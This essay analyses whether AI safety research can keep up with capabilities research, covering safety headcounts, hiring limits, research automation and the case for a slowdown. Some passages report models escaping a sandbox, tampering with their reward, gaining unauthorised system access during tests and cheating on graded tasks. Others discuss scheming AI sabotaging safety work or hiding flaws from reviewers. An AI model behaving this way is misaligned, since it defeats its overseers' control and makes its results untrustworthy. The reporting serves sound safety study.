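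| Longest chain | Researchers | Earliest finish | What would meet the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 40 | 25 years | One more year; extra staff would not help |
| 25 years | 1,000 | 25 years | One more year; extra staff would not help |
| 10 years | 40 | 25 years | One more year or two more researchers |
| 10 years | 100 | 10 years | Already met, with 14 years to spare |
| 40 years | 40 | 40 years | Sixteen more years |

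The trade that Soares rejects can be a good one if the chain takes ten years and there are 40 researchers. They would need 25 years to do 1,000 person-years of work, so they would miss a deadline 24 years away. A project that completed 200 person-years of the parallel work but brought the deadline forward to 22 years would leave 800 person-years, which they could finish in 20 years. The bottleneck is people when W/N, the total work divided by the number of researchers, is greater than L, the length of the chain, and time when L is greater. Nobody has measured W or L for alignment, and Soares chose his figures to illustrate the point.

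Economists usually assume that adding researchers always speeds up research, but less than proportionally. In many of their models, the pace of research is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ measures how well they can work in parallel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers makes research about 1.7 times as fast. At that value, a field would need 11% more researchers to finish in 24 years instead of 26. With λ = 0.4, about the lowest value anyone in this debate has proposed, it would need 22% more.

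On these assumptions, enough extra researchers can always make up for less time. Trammell's factory shows that this cannot be true without limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that λ is hard to estimate, because when progress slows as a field adds researchers, the reason may simply be that the remaining ideas are harder to find. It adds that a growing workforce might do the easily divided tasks first, in which case λ would fall as the number of researchers rose. A relatively small number of extra researchers may therefore make up for a modest shortage of time, while a severe shortage may be impossible to make up with any number.

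### Researchers who think faster

AI could provide more serial thinking time as well as more researchers. A chain of dependent research steps that takes people 25 years could in principle take six months for an AI that thought 50 times as fast. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast. Their best guess is that it would make progress about 20 times as fast as an ordinary AI company. In their comparison, with λ = 0.4, multiplying the staff by 50 helps only as much as multiplying the speed by about five. One reader thought progress would more likely be ten times as fast, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

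Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know and share their code and results directly. But their shared training also gives them shared biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. This matters for Soares's argument about generations, because a thousand copies of a model could all miss the same flaw in a concept. Developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human teams, and a new generation of researchers might then take months to train instead of decades.

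Faster thinking speeds up research most when the sequential steps are mostly thought, and least when they are mostly waiting for experiments. That could favour safety theory over capabilities research. Suppose safety needs 25 years of sequential work, all of it thought, and capabilities needs ten years, half of it spent waiting for training runs. At 50 times human thinking speed, safety would take half a year and capabilities 5.1 years, so safety would finish first instead of capabilities.

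Human supervision could remove much of that advantage. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* points out that if alignment methods depend on human supervisors, the supervisors' speed or number could limit the research. If the safety chain had 20 steps and people needed three months to check each one, the chain would take five and a half years, and capabilities would again finish first.

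## How many people work on each, and what limits hiring

Soares's toy model had 40 researchers. In 2025, the AI safety field had about 600 people doing technical work and about 500 working on policy, governance and advocacy, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The same author's 2022 estimates were about 300 and 100. The figures for the field are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time on safety count as one.

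### Counting safety researchers

To make the count, the author searched for AI safety organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an "intuitive guess" for each. The technical list came to 604 people at 67 active organisations. The largest were the British government's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR with 31.

Very few of these people do the theoretical work that Soares thinks will take longest. The list has eight people at active groups in "agent foundations", the study of what agents and goals are, and four at the Alignment Research Center, which also does theory. Together they make up 2% of the technical field. The rest mostly study existing models, test them, secure them or train new researchers.

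Between 2022 and 2025, the AI safety field grew from 400 to 1,100 people, a compound annual rate of 40%. Technical staff doubled, growing 26% a year, while non-technical staff grew fivefold, or 71% a year. Much of the overall growth therefore came from policy and advocacy, which may help bring about a slowdown but does not get the technical work done.

These rates are uncertain. The 2025 search covered more organisations than the 2022 one, so part of the doubling may come from better searching. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 gives only 21% a year, but it assumes that every organisation has been its present size since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. This assumption makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. One reader remembered at most 30 people working on existential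 risk from AI in 2015, while the model has about 50. Growth from 30 to 604 in ten years would be 35% a year.

The count also misses people. It probably leaves out university researchers who work on making language models honest but don't call it AI safety, and it includes few Chinese groups. Another reader noticed that the new version had raised the figures for past years, and reasoned that the author tends to discover researchers years after they start. If that pattern holds, the true number today would be 50 to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff. The author thought a change of method explained some of the revisions. The list also overcounts in places, because some of its policy institutes spend much of their time on other questions about AI.

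### Headcounts at the leading companies

The closest thing to a count of safety staff for 2026 is a rough estimate covering only four companies, which Olson made for Bloomberg in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the figures. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had more than 11,000 employees between them, and about 373 of these, or 3.4%, worked full-time on safety. OpenAI had about 200 of the 373, and xAI had two or three. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of the year. If it hired no more safety staff, 200 people would be 2.5% of that workforce.

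The 2025 list counts 15 technical safety researchers and ten governance staff at OpenAI, an eighth of Olson's figure six months later. Olson probably used a broader definition, since hiring can hardly explain a gap that large. It may have included people who build filters against misuse or decide what ChatGPT may discuss. Mentat complains that nobody has defined what the 3.4% measures. Replacing the list's 85 technical staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with Olson's 373 would raise the total for the technical field from 604 to about 890.

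### The capabilities workforce

Estimates of the capabilities workforce are rougher still. In a 2023 essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's alignment team, guessed that the world had 100,000 capabilities researchers, citing attendance at a large machine-learning conference. He compared them with 300 alignment researchers. But many attendees work on things like medical scans or shopping recommendations, which does little to advance powerful AI. Counting only employees of the leading companies, on the other hand, includes lawyers and salespeople and leaves out chip designers and academics whose work the companies use.

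| Safety staff | People compared with them | Number per safety worker |
|---|---|---|
| 604 technical staff in 2025 | 100,000 machine-learning researchers worldwide | 166 |
| 1,208, if the count missed half the field | 100,000 machine-learning researchers worldwide | 83 |
| 373 at four companies | The companies' other 10,600 or so employees | 28 |
| 373 at four companies | 3,700, if a third of all staff do capabilities research | 10 |

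Capabilities research is a much larger field than safety research on any of these definitions, but the ratio could be 10 to 1 or more than 150 to 1. Even an exact ratio would not show whether safety research will finish late, because that also depends on how much work each field has left.

The number of capabilities researchers appears to be growing faster than the number of technical safety staff. A reader of the growth analysis pointed to data suggesting that the number of capabilities researchers grows by 30 to 40% a year. If it grows by 35% while technical safety staff grow by 26%, the number of capabilities researchers per technical safety worker rises by about 7% a year and doubles in ten years.

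The safety field may not need to match the size of the capabilities field. The growth analysis compares it with other large technical projects, using rough figures from ChatGPT of about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project and 2,000 for Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine. It concludes that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major problem. If technical safety research grows at 26% a year, it would reach 3,000 people in about seven years. But the genome project had a clear goal and could be divided among laboratories, which is true of only part of alignment research.

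### From applicant to researcher

A newcomer usually applies to a training programme, works there under a mentor, and then looks for a job on someone else's team. The slowest of these steps limits how fast the field can grow.

The best-known programme is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. For summer 2026 it planned its largest cohort so far, with about 120 places and 100 mentors. Because each mentor takes so few newcomers, the number of mentors limits the number of places, and more applicants would mainly make the programme more selective.

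The field is also short of people who can lead. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), MATS interviewed 31 people from across the field and sorted researchers into three types. "Connectors" develop new research directions, "iterators" run experiments quickly within an existing one, and "amplifiers" manage other researchers and make them more productive. Most kinds of organisation wanted iterators above all, but growing groups with 10 to 30 staff needed amplifiers more. Connectors struggled to find jobs, since an organisation that already has a research direction seldom hires someone to develop another. This bears on Soares's worry, because connectors are the people most likely to supply a missing theory, and they have the most trouble getting hired.

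In an invented example, a field has 600 researchers, and 100 of them are mentors who each train two newcomers a year. If 80% of the newcomers want to stay, the field gains 160 potential researchers a year, enough to grow by 27%. If each new team leader can take on five newcomers, hiring all 160 requires 32 new leaders. If only 15 existing researchers are ready to lead, the field can hire 75 newcomers and grows by 12.5%. Doubling the number of applicants or mentors would not increase hiring. Ten more leaders would allow 50 more hires, if there were funding for the posts.

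Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme, reported in 2025 that about 80% of those who had finished it before that year were working on AI safety. Nearly a fifth of these were independent researchers, probably living on grants. Some may prefer to work alone, but others may be independent because there are more trained people than jobs. The figures exclude good applicants whom the programme turned away because it had too few mentors.

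### Pay, computing power and the pull of the laboratories

Some people train in safety and then work on capabilities. Kidd put the share at about 10%, with few of them at the leading AI companies. So of every 100 people trained, roughly 80 join a technical safety field of about 600 people, and ten join a capabilities workforce many times larger. Even if those ten are unusually able, the programme probably helps safety far more than it helps capabilities.

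Capabilities jobs may do more harm by attracting people who would otherwise have considered safety work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One such bonus would pay 400 safety researchers $250,000 each for a year, and 400 is two-thirds of the technical staff in the 2025 count.

Large AI companies can also offer safety researchers more than charities can, including access to unreleased models. Since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it can offer publicly traded shares too. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes one such move, from a large funder of safety research to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's models. Companies also recruit from each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports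 that Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress, left for Anthropic. Vallone may get more done there, but the move didn't increase the number of specialists in the field.

Recruiting from other professions makes the field bigger. In July 2026 Anthropic was hiring 32 specialists to stop people from using its models for nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and fraud, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). A weapons expert or fraud investigator can do much of that work without years of experience in alignment research. Hiring such people is easier than finding someone to lead research on deceptive models, which hardly anyone outside the field has studied.

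Researchers also need computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team broke up in May 2024, and Leike, who had co-led it, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Doubling the size of such a team without giving it more computing power would have halved each researcher's share.

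Competition for staff can also improve how companies behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He finds that once a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them get the job, which would mislead rivals about what recruits care about. A company can also lose staff because of its reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its listing, some because they thought it had pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement.

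### Training newcomers or doing research now

Training newcomers takes experienced researchers away from their own work, which is one reason for Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Whether researchers should give up that time depends on how many years are left.

Suppose a researcher spends the first year entirely on training m newcomers, each of whom then does a fraction q of the researcher's own output. If T years remain, training produces (T − 1)(1 + mq) researcher-years of work, while ignoring the newcomers produces T. Training is better if

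mq(T − 1) > 1.

With two newcomers who each become half as productive as their teacher, mq is 1, and training adds more research than it displaces if more than two years remain. If the newcomers take two years to become useful but the teacher still spends only one year on them, the threshold is three years. The calculation understates the value of training, since most teachers keep doing research while they teach, and some newcomers go on to train others.

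By this reasoning, someone who expects powerful AI in 18 months should do research, while someone who expects it in ten years should probably teach. A slowdown would make training more valuable, because newcomers would have time to become productive. But if capabilities companies also used the time to hire, both fields would grow, and the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers might not improve.

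### Moving engineers across

A company in a hurry can also move experienced engineers from capabilities work to safety work. Anthropic has done this more than once. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company put about 150 product engineers on security, reliability and privacy in April 2026. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining (the first stage of training a model) and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

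By November, according to Nolan, Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the staff came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models efficiently).

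A hundred people is a lot for such a small field. At 26% growth, the technical field in the 2025 count would gain about 157 people in a year, so moving 100 people adds about as many as eight months of growth at that rate. But Nolan and Rojas do not break the 100 down by area, and some may be protecting models' weights (the numbers set during training) from theft rather than doing alignment research.

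Moving researchers from capabilities to safety speeds up safety research and slows capabilities research. Suppose a company has 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and moves 100 from the first group to the second. If research speed is proportional to staff^0.75, the exponent used by the economists in the last section, safety research becomes 68% faster and capabilities research 8% slower. Hiring 100 outsiders for safety would speed up safety research by the same amount without slowing capabilities research. The capabilities slowdown lasts only if the company does not hire replacements or give the work to AI agents.

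A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) counted the transfers among several sacrifices Anthropic had made. These engineers could have been improving its products, so the transfers are better evidence of commitment than a statement of principle, though not evidence that the work will succeed.

Engineers from capabilities teams are especially useful for repairing environments, the tasks that models practise on in reinforcement learning. Flawed environments encourage reward hacking. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case, and problems accumulated. The company stopped all changes to its main environments for about a month while the people responsible tested and fixed them. It flagged more than 10% of those environments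 for faults.

Anthropic then tested how much such faults matter by training a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated computer system, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. None of the company's public models behaved as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic concentrated the flawed environments on purpose, so the experiment does not show what a few of them would do in an ordinary training run. But it does suggest that reinforcement-learning engineers can make a model better aligned by carefully repairing its environments, even if they have no training in alignment theory.

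More staff, however, do not guarantee better judgment. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The spring effort also missed a category of risk. In July the company reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because an outside evaluator's supposedly closed environment was connected to the internet. For most tests, Anthropic had checked only a sample of the transcripts, and only afterwards. Many of its engineers could have built better monitoring for those tests, but it had assigned them to other problems.

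Transferred engineers are also unlikely to replace the few researchers working out how to show that a much stronger system is safe. But they could take over experiments and software work, which would give those researchers more time to think. 100 good engineers could make a large difference if alignment mainly needs the "operational excellence" that Mowshowitz attributes to Amodei's plan. If Lifland is right that many years of slowdown are needed, the engineers can make present systems safer but will not shorten the slowdown by much.

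## Whether AI will speed up safety or capabilities research first

Research automation, using AI systems to do research that people did before, could end the shortage of safety researchers much faster than hiring or transfers can. Once a company has an AI system that can do a safety researcher's job, it can run as many copies as its computing power allows. But it can automate capabilities research in the same way, so the outcome depends on which kind of research speeds up more and which speeds up first.

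In the first section's example, powerful AI was five years away and the means of making it safe were eight. If AI makes capabilities research a times as fast and safety research b times as fast, the gap becomes

8/b − 5/a years.

If safety and capabilities research both become ten times as fast, the gap shrinks from three years to less than four months, though powerful AI still arrives first. If capabilities research becomes ten times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, the gap grows to three and a half years. Safety research finishes first only if its speedup is more than 1.6 times that of capabilities research.

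Timing also matters. If AI made capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030 but didn't do the same for safety research until 2032, capabilities researchers would make 20 years of progress at the old pace in those two years, while safety researchers would make only two years of progress.

### How people can check the results

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate its results. What Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research has a clear score to improve. Anthropic, for instance, regularly asks its newest model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the resulting code ran about three times as fast as the original in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anyone can check this by timing the code, and developers can use the score as a reward in training.

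In ordinary experimental science, which Carlsmith calls "normal science", researchers seldom have a single score to go by, but they can test each other's claims with more experiments. In conceptual research they have neither a score nor experiments, and must rely on "just thinking about it". Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

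A lot of alignment research is experimental, such as testing whether a training method makes a model lie less, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can check this kind of work when AI systems do it. Other parts are conceptual, such as deciding what evidence would justify trusting a system smarter than its testers. In a reply to a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he said it was very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate. He also called restraint on capabilities extremely important, even if people succeed in automating alignment research.

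Some readers thought the division too neat, because experimenters also have to think about concepts, for instance when they ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Carlsmith agreed, but said he was classifying research by the tools for evaluating it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. The readers' point is also a reason for hope, because if good experimental science needs conceptual skill, companies have a commercial reason to build AI that has it.

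### A forecast for ten areas

A forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum applies this kind of reasoning to five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. The author predicted the order in which AI would make them ten times as fast as today, but did not try to predict dates. The author scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means the factor strongly favours a speedup from AI. These scores came from skimming papers in each area and averaging personal ratings with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with the personal ratings given five-thirds the weight of the AI ratings. An area's overall score is the weighted average of its seven factor scores.

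| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks) | 7.35 |
| AI control (preventing harm from models that may be misaligned) | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and running models | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Generating and selecting training data | 6.22 |
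| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Training after the first stage | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Algorithms for the first stage of training | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

The author expects most capabilities areas to speed up before most safety areas, but the two groups overlap. Algorithms for the first stage of training score lower than three of the safety areas because testing them takes so much computing power.

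The next table breaks down the difference of 1.24 between the averages by factor. A positive number in the last column means the factor favours capabilities research.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
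| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk of sabotage by deceptive AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

Without the feedback factor, the gap nearly disappears, with averages of 5.94 for safety and 6.02 for capabilities. Without the factor for deceptive AI, the averages are 5.40 and 6.34, and about three-quarters of the gap remains. On these scores, capabilities research would speed up first even if every AI system were honest, mainly because its results are easier to check. To close the gap through better feedback alone, safety research's feedback score would have to rise from 3.4 to about 7.7, slightly above the current score for capabilities research.

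The computing factor matters almost as much, in the other direction. Without it, the averages are 4.03 and 7.27, and the gap is more than two and a half times as large. The forecast is only moderately bad for safety because its author judged that safety research can use extra labour without many extra chips. That judgment may be too optimistic, because OpenAI's former alignment team sometimes struggled to get enough computing power even with human researchers, and thousands of AI systems doing research would need computing power for far more experiments.

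Adding up the factors also hides bottlenecks. Alignment theory gets the full 10 points for needing little computing power, which is almost three-quarters of its total score. But producing theories with little computing power is of limited use if nobody can tell which ones are right.

### Doubts about the forecast

The author spent about a week on the forecast and describes the model as highly uncertain. The results depend heavily on the weights, and the author is unsure of both the weights and the scores. The model leaves out how easily each area's work can be split among many researchers, where human work would slow it down, the effects of partial automation, and whether researchers would move between areas. A large advance in AI could also speed up every area at nearly the same time, which would make the order matter less.

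One commenter argued that capabilities research will lose some of its advantage in feedback. Once a model can do most week-long tasks, the obvious way to test whether a new version is better is to give it even longer tasks, which take a long time to run. Developers will have to speed up these tests or find a faster substitute. Research on making models cheaper to run avoids this problem because it holds their abilities fixed, and research on the first stage of training avoids it because it can use prediction loss. Safety researchers could never run their own obvious test, which is to give an AI a real chance to take power, and many of the substitutes they use take less time than these long tasks.

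If this objection lowered the feedback scores for the other three capabilities areas to 4 each, the gap between the averages would shrink from 1.24 to 0.72, but capabilities research would still be ahead. The objection also applies mainly to future models. Current models finish most tasks much faster than people do, so the tests are shorter than the time people need for the tasks would suggest.

The same commenter thought the forecast should allow for two quite different cases, one where AI systems scheme and capabilities research speeds up first, and one where they do not scheme and alignment research may keep pace. The author agreed that a better model would do this, and had already halved the weight on scheming because it was uncertain whether scheming would be a problem.

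Another commenter proposed an eighth factor, the usefulness of large amounts of mediocre work. A thousand crude examples of an AI hiding a flaw in a program could help researchers build a monitor, even if none would fool an expert, while a thousand mediocre ideas for improving the first stage of training are worth little. The author accepted that this factor would favour AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities.

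### The speedup at Anthropic

The best evidence on how far AI already speeds up capabilities research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which put the company's progress in October 2026 at about twice its earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They found that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

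The figure was only 1.4 when models from every developer were included. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

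Employees' impressions suggest a far larger effect. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic staff in informal polls estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now try many more. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and it may find nothing useful. People also misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) notes that participants in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

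The amount of code is also a poor guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa, who works at METR, examined what the figure implies for researchers' total output. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and each project needs a fixed amount of other work, then even with instantaneous coding the researcher could finish only twice as many projects, and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that people are writing code they would once have done without, or that the other work has also become faster or less necessary.

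METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on messier tasks might not have accelerated as much. Safety research contains many messier tasks, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The assessment therefore shows that AI is speeding up capabilities research, but not whether safety research is falling further behind.

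Safety researchers may also learn of an acceleration late. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. From figures in the private version of the report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

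### Tests of research skill

AI systems are much better at parts of research than at whole projects. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested something closer to a whole project and found early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

Epoch AI's tests on its own work help to explain the difference. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch judged them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models scored 65% on average in the October round. In November, Hong reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable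 5.2 scored about 82%, still short of the standard for employees.

The remaining faults were mostly failures of judgment. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a problem for any plan in which AI systems check each other's research, because a reviewer that favors the same kind of work as the author will miss the author's mistakes.

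Epoch's tasks cover research on AI trends, not alignment or model building, so they provide little evidence about whether safety or capabilities research will speed up first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that tests alignment and recursive self-improvement separately, which allows a direct comparison. But the benchmark has only 206 tasks across 11 fields, or about 19 per field, so only a large difference between the two scores would be meaningful.

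### AI agents doing alignment research

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on an alignment problem by themselves. The problem was how a weaker model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The researchers scored each method by how much of the difference between the two models it recovered:

(strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model).

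For example, suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 70% after training on the weak model's answers, the method has recovered half the difference.

Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in about 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had more time, since two people working eight-hour days for a week would have put in 112 hours. But the agents cost about $22 an hour, so a company could afford to run many more of them.

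The result did not carry over fully to other settings. The agents' best method recovered 47% on programming problems, about twice the human score, but brought no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. Some agents also cheated. One found that it could run the code in the programming problems against tests and read off the right answers.

This is strong evidence that AI can speed up alignment research once people have turned a problem into something that can be scored. Here the researchers had already done that by choosing a stand-in for superhuman AI and a way to measure success. Designing evaluations has no such score, and METR found none of the models' attempts at it useful. The contrast fits the forecast, in which the quality of feedback accounts for nearly all of the gap between safety and capabilities research.

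The forecast's author also recommends that safety researchers spend their own time turning more problems into measurable ones, for example by training models with known faults for others to detect, or by building simulated contests between an attacking AI and a defending monitor. They could also write detailed project proposals, so that AI systems need less insight to carry them out, and publish failed experiments for future systems to learn from. Some of these tools would also help capabilities researchers, but the author expects safety to gain more.

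A score is useful only while it measures the right thing. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, whose findings appear in METR's *Notes*, had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because an alignment test looked fake or contained an obvious temptation. A team of agents could raise a model's score on such a test without making the model safer.

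### Relying on AI that may be untrustworthy

An AI system that wanted to avoid human control would have a strong reason to sabotage research on detecting deception, but little reason to sabotage work on making training cheaper. It might hide a flaw in a result, or do mediocre work while appearing to try hard. For this reason, four of the five safety areas get the lowest possible mark in the forecast's scores for deceptive AI.

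Honest systems can cause a milder version of the problem. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that a person can usually confirm a gap that an AI reviewer finds in a paper, but cannot confirm that the paper has no gaps when the reviewer finds none. The reader had already seen language models respond politely to an argument and overlook a basic confusion in it.

Differences in how reliably people catch flaws add up when results build on each other. Suppose one in ten of an AI system's results has a serious flaw, and people catch 80% of the flawed results in experimental work but only 20% in conceptual work. Then about 2% of the experimental results they accept are wrong, compared with about 8% of the conceptual ones. If a safety argument depends on ten accepted results, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is about 80% for experimental results and 43% for conceptual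 ones. A scheming AI could do more damage, because it would put its flaws where people are least likely to look.

Carlsmith proposes starting with the work that people can check. Like Leike, he aims first for an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best people. People could judge its work by examining the output or by studying how the AI produces it, for instance by testing whether good behaviour on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Experimental alignment research can improve both methods, which people could then use to hand over conceptual work more safely.

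The plan is reasonable, but it takes time because people have to learn how far to trust each system before they rely on it. Capabilities researchers can skip much of this if they only need a better score. A company in a race may therefore use a new model for capabilities research long before it has grounds to trust that model with alignment theory.

### Giving safety researchers new models first

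To counter this, the forecast's author suggests that a company spend a month using each new model for safety research before using it to improve capabilities. Anthropic has since adopted a shorter wait as an experiment.

How much a head start helps depends on what the company does with it. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and makes both kinds of research 50% faster than the last one did. If capabilities researchers keep using the old model for the first month, they get about 6% less done over the six months. Safety researchers gain nothing unless they have more people or computing power to put the new model to use.

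Suppose that safety research normally gets a tenth of the new model's working time, and the company gives it all of that time for the first month. Over the six months, safety research would get two and a half times as much of the model's work as usual. The wait therefore helps safety research much more if the company also gives it the computing power. The forecast's author separately suggests that companies commit a fixed share of their computing power to automated safety research. Outsiders would need a way to verify such a commitment, and the check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment would have been a step towards that.

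The author also wants safety teams to start building the software they will need to run the new model on their problems, using existing models, so that they don't spend the month writing it and have little time left for research. People still have to check the results, and reviewing a month of work by thousands of agents could take much longer than a month. Developers will also have had little chance to find out whether they can trust a newly trained model. Measurable problems and easily repeated experiments are therefore safer uses of the first month than alignment theory.

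Researchers outside the companies usually get new models last. Brinsa points out that a model can be helping to build its successor inside a company while the public knows only the previous generation. METR neither requested nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models during its assessment. Unless a company also gave outsiders early access, a head start for its own safety staff would leave out most of the technical safety field, including METR and university researchers.

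## The argument for slowing capabilities research

Reserving each new model for safety research for a month would slow capabilities research a little. Larger slowdowns could take several forms, and arguments for or against one form often do not apply to the others.

### Kinds of slowdown

The smallest step toward slowing capabilities research is for one researcher to decline to work on it. The employer can usually hire someone else, so this slows the field only if many researchers decline or those who do are hard to replace. Researchers can also keep working but withhold their results. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) cites the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues, who tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. Journals checked results and recorded who had found them first, but withheld the details.

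In Amodei's version of pacing, companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. A pause can have an end date, while a ban can last until certain conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed the call, including five Nobel laureates.

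A six-month pause ends on schedule even if researchers have learned nothing. If a ban instead lasts until experts reach consensus, a determined minority of them could keep it in force long after further delay has stopped making AI safer.

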